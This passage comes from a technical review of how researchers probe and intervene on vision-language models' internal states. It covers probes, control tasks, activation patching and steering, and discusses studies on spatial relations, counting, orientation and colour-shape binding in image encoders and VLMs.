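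The triangle results show why detection should be confirmed on the same images used to test the fact. Both LLaVA-NeXT models recognised a lone triangle with an F1 score of at least 96%, but scored only 14% and 10% when they had to find the object closest to a triangle. Rizzoli and colleagues infer that the models could recognise the shape but could not use it to pick out an object. That may be right, but the single-object scenes do not rule out that the models failed to recognise the triangle when other objects were present. Asking the models separately which shapes were in the three-object scenes would help to decide between these explanations.

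CIVET tests only small models from 2024 and earlier, so its scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do. It also evaluates only the models' answers, so when an answer misses a relation, CIVET cannot show whether the relation was absent from the model's internal states or present but unused.

### Training a probe and checking what it learned

To find out, an experimenter can train a linear probe on those states. Theodoridis and colleagues first put all the entries of the recorded vectors on a common scale, using their average and spread in the training images. They then adjusted the probe's weights to reduce its errors on those images. They tried several learning rates, which set the size of the adjustments, kept the one that worked best on a second set of images, and measured accuracy on a third. The test images always came from a simulated town that was not in the training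 images, so the probe could not succeed by memorising streets.

The same precaution applies to objects. Suppose that most photographs of a mug and a plate have the mug on the left. A probe could then do well on "left or right?" just by detecting the mug, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the model represents the relation. Even with a balanced set, a probe might learn how that particular mug looks on that particular table. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore never split photographs of the same two objects between the training and test data. Theodoridis and colleagues took some of their probes, which were trained on images from a driving simulator, and tested them on real street photographs. The probes for the presence and number of pedestrians mostly still worked, which is good evidence that they had learned something more general than the simulator's quirks.

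A probe trained on internal states from positions after the question can also pick up cues from the question's wording. *Mirage Probes* (2026) checks for this by training a simple classifier on the words alone. Its probes could detect when a VLM with no image was answering as if it had one, but the classifier could not, so the probes probably did not rely on the wording.

Chandhok and colleagues checked their probes with a control task, which they credit to Hewitt and Liang among others. They shuffled the labels at random and trained the probes again. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

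selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 55% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 percentage points. A probe with 95% and 85% is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 10 points. It is weaker evidence that the VLM represents the fact, because it can learn almost any labels and its success on the true ones may come more from the probe than from the VLM.

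How the experimenter shuffles the labels matters. If every image gets its own random label, even a probe that memorises well cannot predict the labels of new images, so control accuracy on those images will be near chance. Higher accuracy would reveal a leak, such as near-copies of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. To measure memorisation, the experimenter has to assign the random labels by a rule that carries over to the test images, for example by giving each kind of object one random label. A probe that recognises the objects can then learn the labels by rote. Such rote learning cannot help on the real task if the experimenter holds out whole kinds of object.

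### What a failed probe leaves open

A linear probe can fail even when the vector determines the fact. Suppose an image contains a mug and a bowl, one red and one blue, and the vector has two relevant entries. The first, x, is +1 if the mug is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second, y, is +1 if the red object is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The mug is red exactly when x and y have the same sign, or xy = +1. A linear probe can only add weighted entries, not multiply them, so it can get at most three of the four possible arrangements right. A small non-linear network could get all four.

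The driving scenes gave a similar result. When Theodoridis and colleagues probed the averaged patch vectors of the image encoder, the probes did little better than chance at identifying which of a truck's blinkers was on. In the middle layers of the language model, accuracy at short distances rose from roughly 10% to 90% on the scale that sets chance at zero. The language model must have computed the answer from information in the encoder's output that the averaging had hidden.

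The theory of usable information makes this precise by asking how much a given family of readers can learn from a vector. A reader assigns a probability to each label, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. The usable information for a family is

(lowest average loss without the vector) − (lowest average loss with the vector),

where both terms use the best reader in the family. If "left" and "right" are equally common, the first term is 1 bit. If the best linear probe is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, the second is about 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of usable information. Adding more readers to the family can only raise this amount. Unlike information in the ordinary sense, it can also increase from one layer to the next, because a later layer may turn the same facts into a form that linear probes can read.

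The access failures that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found in dual encoders are a gap between two families of readouts. Linear probes identified which object was on the left with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder, while ordinary captions stayed near chance. In a VLM that writes answers, the readout that matters most is the rest of the model.

### Changing the internal states

Finding out what the rest of the model does with a fact requires an intervention. The simplest in principle is erasure, which in one form goes by the name of amnesic probing. The experimenter trains a linear probe to read the fact from a vector f. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, then

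f′ = f − (w · f)w

removes the direction that the probe relied on. A new probe may find the fact in another direction, so the experimenter repeats the step until no linear probe beats chance. The rest of the model then runs on the altered vectors. If its answers about colour get worse, and removing the same number of random directions does much less damage, the model was probably using what the experimenter removed.

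Erasure can lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much a model uses a property such as colour. If red objects in the data tend to be round, erasing colour may also remove some information about shape, and the model's answers may change for that reason. If the answers stay the same, the model may still be using a non-linear trace of the colour or a copy stored at another position.

Theodoridis and colleagues instead added the probe's direction to the internal states, a method called steering. When a model described a scene with one pedestrian, steering could make it leave the pedestrian out or mention two, while most of the description stayed accurate. Steering worked for every type of fact they studied except orientation, which their probes had mostly failed to read. These results show that a direction can affect the answer, but they are less informative about how much it matters on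 an ordinary image, because the experimenter chooses how strongly to add it.

Activation patching avoids that problem by using states that the model itself produced. For the traffic light, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image with the red light and save the vectors at chosen positions in one layer, e.g., the visual tokens that cover the lamp.
2. Run it with the same question on the image with the green light, and note the answer margin m = log p(red) − log p(green).
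3. Repeat the second run, but replace the vectors at those positions with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far m has moved towards "red".

If patching raises the margin for the green light from −3 to +1, a change of 4, the odds of "red" against "green" increase by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The two images must be a minimal pair, because the saved vectors also carry any other difference between them. As a control, the experimenter can patch in vectors from another image with a green light, which should barely change the margin.

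The choice of position matters. Replacing every visual token before the first layer amounts to swapping the images, and replacing the final vector at the last position amounts to swapping the answers. Both always work completely, so we learn nothing from either. Patches between these two extremes are informative because they show whether the model carries the colour from the lamp's tokens to the place where the answer forms. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, Golovanevsky and others have already applied activation patching to pairs of images in LLaVA. Blurring the object in the image is a cruder method because it removes much more than one fact.

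### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An experimenter has 200 minimal pairs of images, each showing the same object once in red and once in green. Half of the objects are usually red, like fire engines, and half are usually green, like frogs. The experimenter always asks the model whether the object is red or green. The experimenter tests the probe only on kinds of object absent from its training data and uses shuffled labels for the control. The last column shows how far the answer margin moves, on average, towards the colour in the other image when the experimenter patches in the object's visual tokens from a middle layer.

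| Model | Detects the object | Single images correct | Both images correct | Probe | Control | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 50% | 7.0 |
| B | 98% | 50% | 2% | 51% | 50% | 0.0 |
| C | 98% | 51% | 4% | 94% | 51% | 0.1 |
| D | 98% | 52% | 6% | 94% | 50% | 2.1 |
| E | 98% | 52% | 6% | 94% | 51% | 2.0 |
| F | 55% | 50% | 3% | 52% | 50% | 0.0 |

Model A represents the colours and uses them. The other five models get about half of the single images right, as they would by guessing, but they get both images right in only 2% to 6% of pairs. Guessing independently on each image would get both right in 25% of pairs. The five models score lower because they nearly always give the same answer to both images in a pair, so one answer must be wrong. Minimal pairs reveal this pattern but do not show why the models repeat their answers.

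For model B, neither the probe nor patching detects the colour, which is evidence that the model does not represent it. The colour could still be present in a form that the probe cannot read and the later layers do not use, so a sensible next test is a non-linear probe or one that reads each image patch separately. If patching had moved the margin by 2 units even though the probe failed, that would have shown that the probe was too weak.

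Model C has the colour in its visual tokens, but patching it in hardly changes the odds, as we would expect if the fact were present but unused. The probe is wrong on 24 of the 400 images (6%), so it must be right on at least 172 of the 196 images that the model gets wrong. A control accuracy of 90% would have undermined this conclusion, because the probe could then have succeeded without a representation of colour.

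In models D and E, the patch multiplies the odds by seven or eight, so the colour affects the answer, but not enough to change which answer is most likely. The experimenter has to look at the wrong answers to see what outweighs it. If 180 of model D's 192 errors give the object's usual colour, so that it calls green fire engines red and red frogs green, this supports displacement by stored knowledge. If 180 of model E's 192 errors are "red", for frogs as well as for fire engines, the likelier cause is a preference for one of the two words, and the experimenter should change the format of the question before drawing conclusions about vision.

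Model F has almost the same scores as model B, but it detects the object in only 55% of the images. Its results are weak evidence about whether it represents colours until the experimenter repeats the analysis on only the pairs in which it detected the object both times.

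## Whether image encoders keep properties and relations

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on a large scale with ARO, a test that changes captions rather than images. They took photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects, properties and relations. They cropped each photograph to two objects and paired it with a correct caption and a swapped one, so guessing between the captions gives 50% accuracy. One part of the test (23,937 items) swaps the participants in a relation, so "the dog is behind the tree" becomes "the tree is behind the dog". Another (28,748 items) swaps properties, so "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door".

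CLIP chose the right caption for 62% of the property items. It averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verb relations. The other three models in the study, which have additional layers that process the image and the caption together, did better on properties (73% to 88%) but not reliably on relations. BLIP scored 66% on spatial relations and 56% on verb relations, and Flava scored only 25% on relations overall. A model that ignored word order would score about 50%, so something else must have led Flava to choose the wrong captions.

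Even CLIP's modest score on relations depends on how the results are averaged. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, got 51.8% for one version of CLIP when they weighted every item equally. The original figure for that version was 59%, averaged with equal weight for each relation.

VL-CheckList, also from 2022, replaced one word in a correct caption, instead of swapping two, to make an object, property or relation wrong. CLIP scored 64% on relations. This is more surprising than its scores on ARO, because the two captions contain different words and even a bag-of-words model could tell them apart.

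Neither test can show what the image encoder kept. A dual encoder scores the first caption higher when z · (t₁ − t₂) is positive, where z is the image vector and t₁ and t₂ are the two caption vectors. If the caption vectors are nearly the same, the scores will be nearly equal whatever z contains. To find out which encoder is responsible, an experimenter has to examine each one separately.

### What the caption vector loses

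Garg and Shani examined the text encoder. They generated captions of up to five sentences, such as "A cup is on a table", from Visual Genome's labels, and then changed one relation ("on" to "beneath") or one colour. They trained a linear probe to predict the relation, out of 16, from CLIP's vectors for the original captions, and tested it on the edited ones. Their score is the share of edited captions for which the probe predicts the new relation, minus the share expected by chance.

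For relations, a probe given only word counts scored 0.372 (about 43% correct), while a probe given CLIP's caption vector scored 0.070 (about 13% correct). For colours, the two scores were close, at 0.332 and 0.312. When Garg and Shani probed the vectors at the relation word, they got 0.930 out of a possible 0.938. The text encoder therefore encodes a relation word such as "beneath", but this information is mostly lost in the single vector that represents the caption.

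Part of the loss comes from encoding five sentences in one vector. When CLIP encoded only the edited sentence, its vector kept 52% of the word-count score for relations and 98% for colours. CLIP's vectors also only weakly encoded which object stands in the relation to which. A probe could tell captions like "cat on mat" from "mat on cat" 57% of the time, and some of that may reflect which order is more plausible.

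Garg and Shani's finding that spatial information falls below a bag-of-words baseline is therefore about captions. They never changed an image or probed an image encoder, so the finding is not evidence that image encoders lose relations. But it is a reason to doubt that ARO and VL-CheckList showed such a loss, because a caption vector that barely changes between "on" and "beneath" would produce low scores even if the image vector represented the relation perfectly.

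### Street scenes, layer by layer

Theodoridis and colleagues examined the image side directly. They trained probes on every layer of the image encoder and the language model, and on the output of the projector. Their six small VLMs were Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL, two versions of VST, which its developers trained for spatial tasks, and DriveFusionQA, which its developers trained for driving. The rendered scenes covered four kinds of fact, with two examples of each:

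- presence: whether there is a pedestrian, or a traffic barrel
- count: how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four
- spatial relation: which of a truck's blinkers is on, and on which side of the road a pedestrian is walking
- orientation: whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, is moving left or right

The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models, in percent, at the shortest distance (10 metres for the side of the road and 5 metres for the rest). The encoder probe uses the average of the patch vectors in the last layer of the image encoder. The other probe uses the last position in the last layer of the language model, where the model produces its answer.

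| Fact | Guessing | Encoder probe | Language model probe | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 50 | 93–100 | 95–100 | 87–100 |
| Barrel present | 50 | 94–99 | 100 | 82–100 |
| Number of pedestrians | 20 | 61–74 | 82–89 | 76–87 |
| Number of barrels | 20 | 74–95 | 96–98 | 74–91 |
| Which blinker is on | 50 | 53–58 | 89–100 | 50–100 |
| Side of the road | 50 | 63–74 | 98–100 | 63–100 |
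| Pedestrian's direction | 50 | 56–71 | 61–67 | 45–53 |
| Bicycle's direction | 50 | 70–86 | 75–87 | 38–50 |

Presence was the easiest fact to read, and at short distances it stayed readable throughout the language model. Counts were less clear in the encoder but became clearer later. In Ovis2.5, for example, accuracy on the number of pedestrians at 10 metres rose from about 74% to 90% between layers 12 and 16 of the language model. Barrels were easier to count than pedestrians, probably because they stood in a row while the pedestrians could overlap.

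The encoder column understates how much the encoders keep about the two spatial relations, because averaging over the whole image discards the layout. When the left and right parts of the image were averaged separately, probes on the encoder identified which blinker was on with about 93% accuracy in Ovis2.5 and 87% in Qwen3-VL, and identified the side of the road almost perfectly. InternVL3.5 answered the blinker question at chance, although the probe on its last layer was right 99.9% of the time, so its errors on that question arose after the information had reached the last layer.

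By contrast, even with the two parts averaged separately, probes could read a pedestrian's orientation only partially, at 5 metres and in the middle layers of the encoder, and accuracy fell in later layers. The bicycle is larger, and its orientation was easier to read at short distances, especially in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. But neither orientation became much easier to read in the language model, and no model's answers were much better than chance. In InternVL3.5, the projector made orientation much harder to read.

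Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances. This fits the results for the bicycle well but those for the pedestrian less well, because the pedestrian's direction had already become harder to read within the encoder, and most of these models pass only the encoder's last layer to the language model. However, information that has become harder to read may still be there. In Ovis2.5, probes on the averaged patches identified the side of the road with 88% accuracy at the best encoder layer and only 63% at the last, yet the language model recovered it almost perfectly.

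All the facts became harder to read as the objects moved away. From 20 metres on, probes on the encoder were close to chance for the bicycle's direction, and the blinkers were no longer clearly readable even in the language model. Theodoridis and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the encoder. This interpretation needs the same caution, because a pedestrian at 30 metres fills a box of 49 by 92 pixels, about 1/460 of the image, and averaging all the patches would greatly dilute any information about the pedestrian.

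There is direct evidence that dilution explains part of the decline. At 50 metres, the presence of a pedestrian became easier to read inside the language model, with a 32% increase for Ovis2.5, so the visual tokens must have contained information that the probe missed when it used their average. No later layer recovered the fact for the distant blinkers, which is better evidence of a real loss, though the language model might also have failed to extract information that was present.

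For facts with two possible values, each test used only 100 images per distance, and the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals averaged about 8 points below the reported accuracies. On real street photographs, the presence probes were right 82% to 98% of the time and the count probes 62% to 90%, though the count test used only 52 photographs. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test the spatial or orientation probes on real images.

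### Mirroring an image to find left and right

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou investigated what happens to left and right when ten dual encoders pool their patch vectors into one whole-image vector. They started from the fact that a mirror exchanges left and right and changes little else:

1. Put a photograph through the encoder to get its whole-image vector, z.
2. Mirror the photograph and put it through the same encoder to get a second vector, z′.
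3. Compute the part that stays the same, z₊ = (z + z′)/2, and the part that changes sign, z₋ = (z − z′)/2.
4. Train a probe on z₋ to say which object is on the left.

Suppose that a photograph's vector z is (3, 5, 1) and its mirror image's vector z′ is (3, 1, 1). Then z₊, the part that stays the same, is (3, 3, 1), and z₋, the part that changes sign, is (0, 2, 0). Adding them gives z, and subtracting z₋ from z₊ gives z′. A linear probe with weights w gives the two images scores that differ by 2w · z₋. Therefore z₊ cannot help a linear probe tell an image from its mirror image, and probes trained on z₊ to do so scored exactly 50%.

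Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied the method to 412 clean photographs of one object on, under, left of or right of another. Probes on z₋ identified the side with 77% to 99% accuracy, compared with 65% to 94% for probes on the whole vector. The median gain was 14 points. Removing z₊ probably helped because z₊ carries a lot of information unrelated to the side, such as what the objects are. There was no gain for "on" and "under", which a left-right mirror does not swap.

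They then tested whether the same information could be recovered using captions, by checking whether a caption matched a photograph or its mirror image more closely. In the encoder DFN-B, the correct caption matched the right image 63% of the time, but the opposite caption matched that same image 62% of the time. The 63% therefore mainly reflected a bias toward unmirrored photographs. After correcting for this bias, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%.

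The reason lies in the directions of the vectors. Let Δ be the difference between the average image vectors for "left" and "right", and δ the difference between the two captions' vectors. The average advantage of the correct caption is

Δ · δ = ‖Δ‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. Even if the image vectors for left and right are far apart, the captions gain nothing when θ is 90 degrees. For ordinary phrasings, the angle between the captions' direction and the one that best separated the images was within 5 degrees of a right angle in every encoder. Directions that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou fitted within the space that captions mostly occupy reached 69% to 97%. That space could therefore express the difference, but the sentences people would actually write do not.

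The probes on clean photographs have two limitations. A VLM does not receive a mirrored copy of each image, so the results for the whole vector better reflect what a single image provides. Only one of the two objects moves between matched photographs, so a probe might succeed by detecting which side of the image that object is on, without any information about the other object.

### When both positions stay filled

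The second experiment rules out that shortcut. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou cut two objects out of photographs and pasted them onto a plain background in four arrangements, with object A to the right of, below, to the left of, and above object B. They kept both objects upright and made 300 such sets of four images. In each set, the two side-by-side images have objects in the same two positions and differ only in which object is where.

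Linear probes on the whole-image vector identified whether the objects were side by side or one above the other at least 99.8% of the time, but identified which object was on which side only 46% to 59% of the time. They scored 48% to 51% when choosing among all four arrangements, about the score expected from identifying the axis and guessing the order. Non-linear probes did little better, with a best result of 61% for one encoder. These probes detected an artificial signal of the same strength, planted in the same data, at least 97.8% of the time, so they were not simply too weak.

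A probe of the patch vectors identified the correct arrangement out of four in 81% to 99% of the images. The information is therefore lost when the patch vectors are pooled, whereas with the clean photographs it was present but the model failed to access it.

The same thing seems to happen in ordinary photographs. On cluttered scenes from the VSR collection, linear probes on the whole-image vector scored 48% to 53% at telling left from right, while a text-only baseline scored 50%. Clutter was the likely cause, since the scores stayed near chance when Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested only frequent object pairs and followed the same procedure as for the clean photographs. On that smaller set, probes on the patch vectors scored 72% to 75%.

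### Repairing the loss without training

The reader of the patch vectors is simple enough to work out by hand, and it has no learned parameters. Each patch j has a horizontal position xⱼ, from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right, and a vector pⱼ that one can compare with captions. To score "a dog to the left of a sofa", compute

Σ xⱼ × (pⱼ · t(sofa) − pⱼ · t(dog)),

where t(sofa) and t(dog) are the vectors for captions that name only one object. Suppose that one patch at −0.5 matches "dog" with a score of 1, one at +0.5 matches "sofa" with a score of 1, and all other matches are zero. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the animals and furniture change places, it is −1.

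Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added this score to ordinary caption matching and searched 118,287 photographs. For left and right, the ten encoders had ranked an image with the correct arrangement above one with the reverse arrangement 51% to 53% of the time. Adding the score raised this to 81% to 96%. Among 21 images that all contained the correct two kinds of object, it raised the share of searches that ranked the correct image first from about 5% to between 37% and 75%.

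The repair shows that the relation can be recovered from the patch grid, but no patch vector has to contain anything like "left of". The patches need only indicate what is where, and the formula works out the relation from those positions. The formula needs a query that someone has already split into two objects and a relation. When an automatic parser had to split ordinary sentences instead, average accuracy on left and right fell from 87% to 63%. The formula also gives each object a single position, so it has trouble with a room that contains several chairs.

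Training on captions that state relations did not help models tell left from right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 dual encoders from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation, up to 100%. Accuracy on left and right averaged 50.0% and showed no upward trend as that share increased. Even when every caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" captions had a cosine similarity of 0.987. They argue that this is because the training objective never forces the model to separate two words that occur in almost identical contexts.

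If that explanation is right, it should help to add each image's left-right counterpart to the same training batch, so that the model has to tell them apart. Models trained this way scored 47% to 53%. An existing CLIP model fine-tuned on 256,000 pairs in three different ways scored 49% to 52%. Earlier work had raised accuracy from 49% to 56–57% with synthetic images and their swapped versions, but on a different test, where the model chose a caption for an image. The negative result covers only the methods and amounts of data that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried, and a larger effort might still succeed.

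### Finding one object in a crowd

Pooling can also separate properties from their objects. Michalkiewicz and colleagues drew scenes with one small target, a circle or a triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other objects. A probe had to identify which of the six combinations of colour and shape was present. Only the target had one of these combinations, though some of the other objects shared its colour and some its shape. The researchers kept the image encoder, a version of SigLIP with 729 patches, unchanged and varied only how they reduced its patch vectors to one.

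Two of the methods were the plain average and the encoder's own whole-image vector. A third averaged only the patches that covered the target, which requires knowing where it is and so serves as an upper bound. The fourth, the "foveated" probe, learns which patches to favour. It compares each patch vector xᵢ with a learned vector q and computes

z = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp(x̂ᵢ · q / T),

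where x̂ᵢ is a normalised copy of xᵢ and T controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained q only on the correct answers and never told the probe where the target was.

With the target alone on the canvas, every method was at least 99.6% accurate. For the crowded scenes, an item counted as correct only if the probe was right both before and after an edit to the target's colour or shape, so guessing would succeed 1/6 × 1/6 = 2.8% of the time. The encoder's own vector reached 3.2%, the plain average 3.5%, the foveated probe 93.5% and the upper bound 99.3%.

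The errors also suggest that the pooled vectors contained information about how common circles and triangles were in the whole scene, and that the average-based probe predicted the target's shape from this. On unedited scenes, the probe's accuracy rose by 28 points when the number of distractors with the target's shape increased from one to three, and fell by 25 points when the number with the other shape increased by the same amount. The foveated probe's accuracy hardly changed.

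The advantage of patch vectors over the pooled vector was smaller in real photographs. Michalkiewicz and colleagues asked about two objects of the same kind in one photograph, such as the colour of the upper animal and then of the lower one, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. A model given only the questions got 2.3%, the pooled vectors got about 4%, and a foveated probe that used the question to choose patches got 17%. Averaging the patches inside the correct box still gave only 33%, which is about 57% accuracy on each question if the two answers were independent. Noisy labels and multicoloured objects explain some of the remaining errors, but we can't tell how much. The photographs show that patch vectors hold more than the pooled vector, but the evidence that they hold nearly everything comes from the drawings.

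### Shared neurons as a possible cause of loss

Another argument that encoders really lose information is that they use the same neurons for several features, which is known as superposition. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) used 500 simple images of coloured shapes to look for superposition in one CLIP image encoder. They recorded 24,576 neurons and, for each one, counted the features in the 30 images that activated it most. One neuron responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

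Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then measured how strongly the most selective neurons favoured both features in each pair. Pairs that shared neurons more strongly tended to have average image vectors that were closer together, and images with those features tended to be easier to misclassify. They call the correlation weak and leave causation to future work.

Features can share neurons without losing information. Suppose one neuron computes c + s and another c − s, where c is the evidence for a circle and s the evidence for a square. Both neurons respond to both shapes, but half the sum of their outputs is c and half the difference is s. Information is at risk only when more features are active at once than the encoder's neurons can keep apart. The misclassification test also looks for confusion between features, which is a different error from attaching the right colour to the wrong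 object.

Their heat maps are closer to a test of binding. For the caption "a green square" and an image of a red square and a green circle, the map highlighted both objects. But the map shows which parts of the image raise the caption's score, which is computed from the whole-image vector, so the patch vectors may still have had the colours and shapes correctly paired.

### Which facts survive, and how far

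The evidence is clearest when divided by type of fact and stage of processing. In the table, "whole-image vector" includes the average of the patches.

| Fact | Patch vectors | Whole-image vector | Caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearby object is present | Readable | Readable | No result here |
| Colour and shape of a lone object | Readable | Readable | Mostly works, as in CIVET |
| Colour and shape of one object among many | Readable in drawings, partly in photographs | Near chance | Weak in CLIP (62% on ARO) |
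| Left or right, clean photographs | Readable | Readable | At chance with ordinary captions |
| Left or right, both positions filled or cluttered scenes | Readable, less so in clutter | Near chance | At chance |
| Number of objects, up to four | Present, since the language model improves on it | Partly readable | No result here |
| Direction of a nearby bicycle | Readable in the better encoders | Partly readable | No result here |
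| Direction of a nearby pedestrian | Weak | Weak | No result here |
| Which blinker is on, from 20 metres | Little sign of it | Near chance | No result here |

Most of the losses occur in the last two columns, at stages that a VLM like LLaVA bypasses. Its image encoder more plausibly causes errors about small, distant details and the direction a person is facing than confusion between left and right among large, nearby objects. Even for those details and directions, the evidence is limited because the probes averaged the patches over large regions of the image. A foveated probe on the encoder's last layer, trained on the same street scenes, would be a much better test of whether the pedestrian's direction is missing.

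## Whether properties are tied to the right object

The patch vectors can hold every colour and shape in an image, but the VLM still has to report each colour with the right shape. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. How hard it is depends on how the model codes colours and shapes. With eight of each, a conjunctive code needs 64 units, one for each combination, such as "red square". A compositional code needs only 16, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a red square and a blue circle activate the same four units as a blue square and a red circle. Campbell and colleagues blame many errors about crowded images on this trade-off between generalising and keeping objects apart.

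### CLIP with one object and with two

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP chose among five captions for each image, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. With one object in the image, CLIP was right 92% of the time. With two objects that differed in colour and shape, it was right 31% of the time. Two of the four wrong captions paired one object's colour with the other's shape. For an image of a red cube and a yellow sphere, where the right caption was "red cube", these were "red sphere" and "yellow cube".

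If CLIP registered both colours and both shapes but not which colour went with which shape, it could rule out most captions but would have to guess among the remaining three. It would be right about 33% of the time, and nearly all its errors would get one feature right. The results were close to this, with 53% of errors getting only the colour wrong, 45% only the shape and under 2% both. The fit is not perfect, because these figures cover eight of the 24 combinations. CLIP scored only 7% on brown cubes and green cylinders, so it must also have preferred some captions to others.

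Training CLIP on two-object images raised its accuracy to 87% on the colour-shape combinations in the training data, but its accuracy on eight new combinations fell to 0.25%. It had apparently learned which captions tended to be right rather than how to pair colours with shapes.

CLIP's scores depend on its whole-image vector, which a VLM like LLaVA does not use. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of the pairing such a vector loses. They define binding information as

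I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where O lists which combinations of colour and shape are in the image, Z is the vector or set of vectors under study, and H measures uncertainty in bits. As with usable information, the second term comes from the loss of a probe. Each image contained 18 of 64 possible combinations, and H(O) was 39.9 bits.

The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from DINOv2's summary vector. A probe that learned which patches to use recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the full set of patch vectors. A linear probe on the summary vector recovered only 5.7 bits, and nearly all of that followed from knowing which colours and shapes were present. A probe that could multiply pairs of the vector's entries recovered 17.9 bits, so linear probes miss most of the information in the summary vector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these figures shows that a model uses the information.

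### Search, counting and description

Campbell and colleagues looked for signs of interference in the answers of four commercial VLMs (GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5). Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so their scores are out of date, but how the errors varied with the image's contents is still useful for testing the theory.

In the first task, Campbell and colleagues had the models search for a target among 4 to 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, the models were always right, regardless of the number of circles. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as more were added. Detecting any green is enough to find the green circle, but finding the green L requires tying the colour to the letter, so adding objects reduced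 accuracy only when the task required this binding.

In the counting task, accuracy was high for up to five objects and fell sharply with six or more. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. However, swapping colours or shapes among identical red circles changes nothing, so such swaps cannot explain why the model miscounts them. The model may instead fail to tie each circle to its place in the image, which is a broader kind of binding failure.

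In the third task, models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, which can lead a model to report a yellow X that isn't there. Errors increased with both the number of these sets and the number of objects. This supports the theory, but the study measured errors by the number of edits needed to correct the model's list, which doesn't distinguish swaps from omissions and misread colours.

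GPT-4v reported all the features correctly 85% of the time when three pairs of objects appeared in one image, and 100% of the time when each pair had its own image. Interference between objects would explain this difference, but separate images may also have given the model more visual tokens for each object.

Campbell and colleagues compare these results to human vision under time pressure, when people also make binding errors. People can count about four to six objects at a glance, which is close to the point where the models' accuracy fell. Campbell and colleagues took the human results from published findings and did not test people on the same images. The comparison is also loose because their search and counting prompts told the models to describe every object before answering, and people who did this would no longer be relying on a glance.

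### Position as an index

Models do often describe the right object, so they must have some way to bind. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for it in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, and had it complete the caption. Their evidence suggests that the model works in three steps:

1. For each object already in the caption, it uses the colour and shape to find where that object is in the image.
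2. From those positions, it works out the position of the object that it should describe next.
3. It uses this position to find the right patches, and retrieves the colour and shape from them.

The position does not depend on the object's colour or shape, so the model can keep separate, reusable features for colours and shapes and use the position to look up which ones belong together.

Assouel and colleagues first checked which images produced similar internal vectors at the last position of the prompt. Around layer 19, the vectors were most similar when the missing objects were in similar places, and in later layers, when the objects shared a colour or shape. The model thus seems to compute where the missing object is before it retrieves what it looks like.

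Assouel and colleagues then used patching to test whether the model relies on these steps. Suppose an image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption already mentions the square. The model should describe the circle on the right. In a second image, the two objects have swapped places, so the model should describe the circle on the left. They took the output of individual attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, from the second run and inserted it into the first. Patching a head that carries the colour should not change the answer, because the circle is blue in both images. Patching a head that carries the position should make the model answer "red", because the object on the left in the first image is red. Heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21. When the second image instead had a different object in the same place,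 the heads that changed the answer to the new object's colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27.

Another intervention changed the labels by which the model finds the patches. In attention, each patch has a vector called a key, which determines how strongly a later position attends to it. Assouel and colleagues calculated the average difference D between the keys at two places, A and B, and then exchanged the labels:

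new key at A = old key at A + D
new key at B = old key at B − D.

When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B, even though the image had not changed. The intervention worked 93% to 99% of the time in layers 21 to 28, depending on the two places, and was much less effective in earlier layers. This is strong evidence that the model represents which colour goes with which shape and uses that information, at least in simple images.

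Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found similar indices in five VLMs from three families. One of their experiments clearly distinguishes a position from a colour. The model sees three squares in a row and has to name the colour of the one on the left, which is red. The third square is blue. In a second image, the right answer is the third square, which is black. The experimenter then replaces the vector at the last token of the first run with the one from the second run. If that vector carries a colour, the model should answer "black", and if it carries a position, the model should answer "blue". In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer stayed "red" for patches up to layer 19, became "blue" for patches at layers 20 to 22 and was "black" for patches at later layers. "Blue" was not the right answer in either run, so the patches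 at layers 20 to 22 must have transferred the position.

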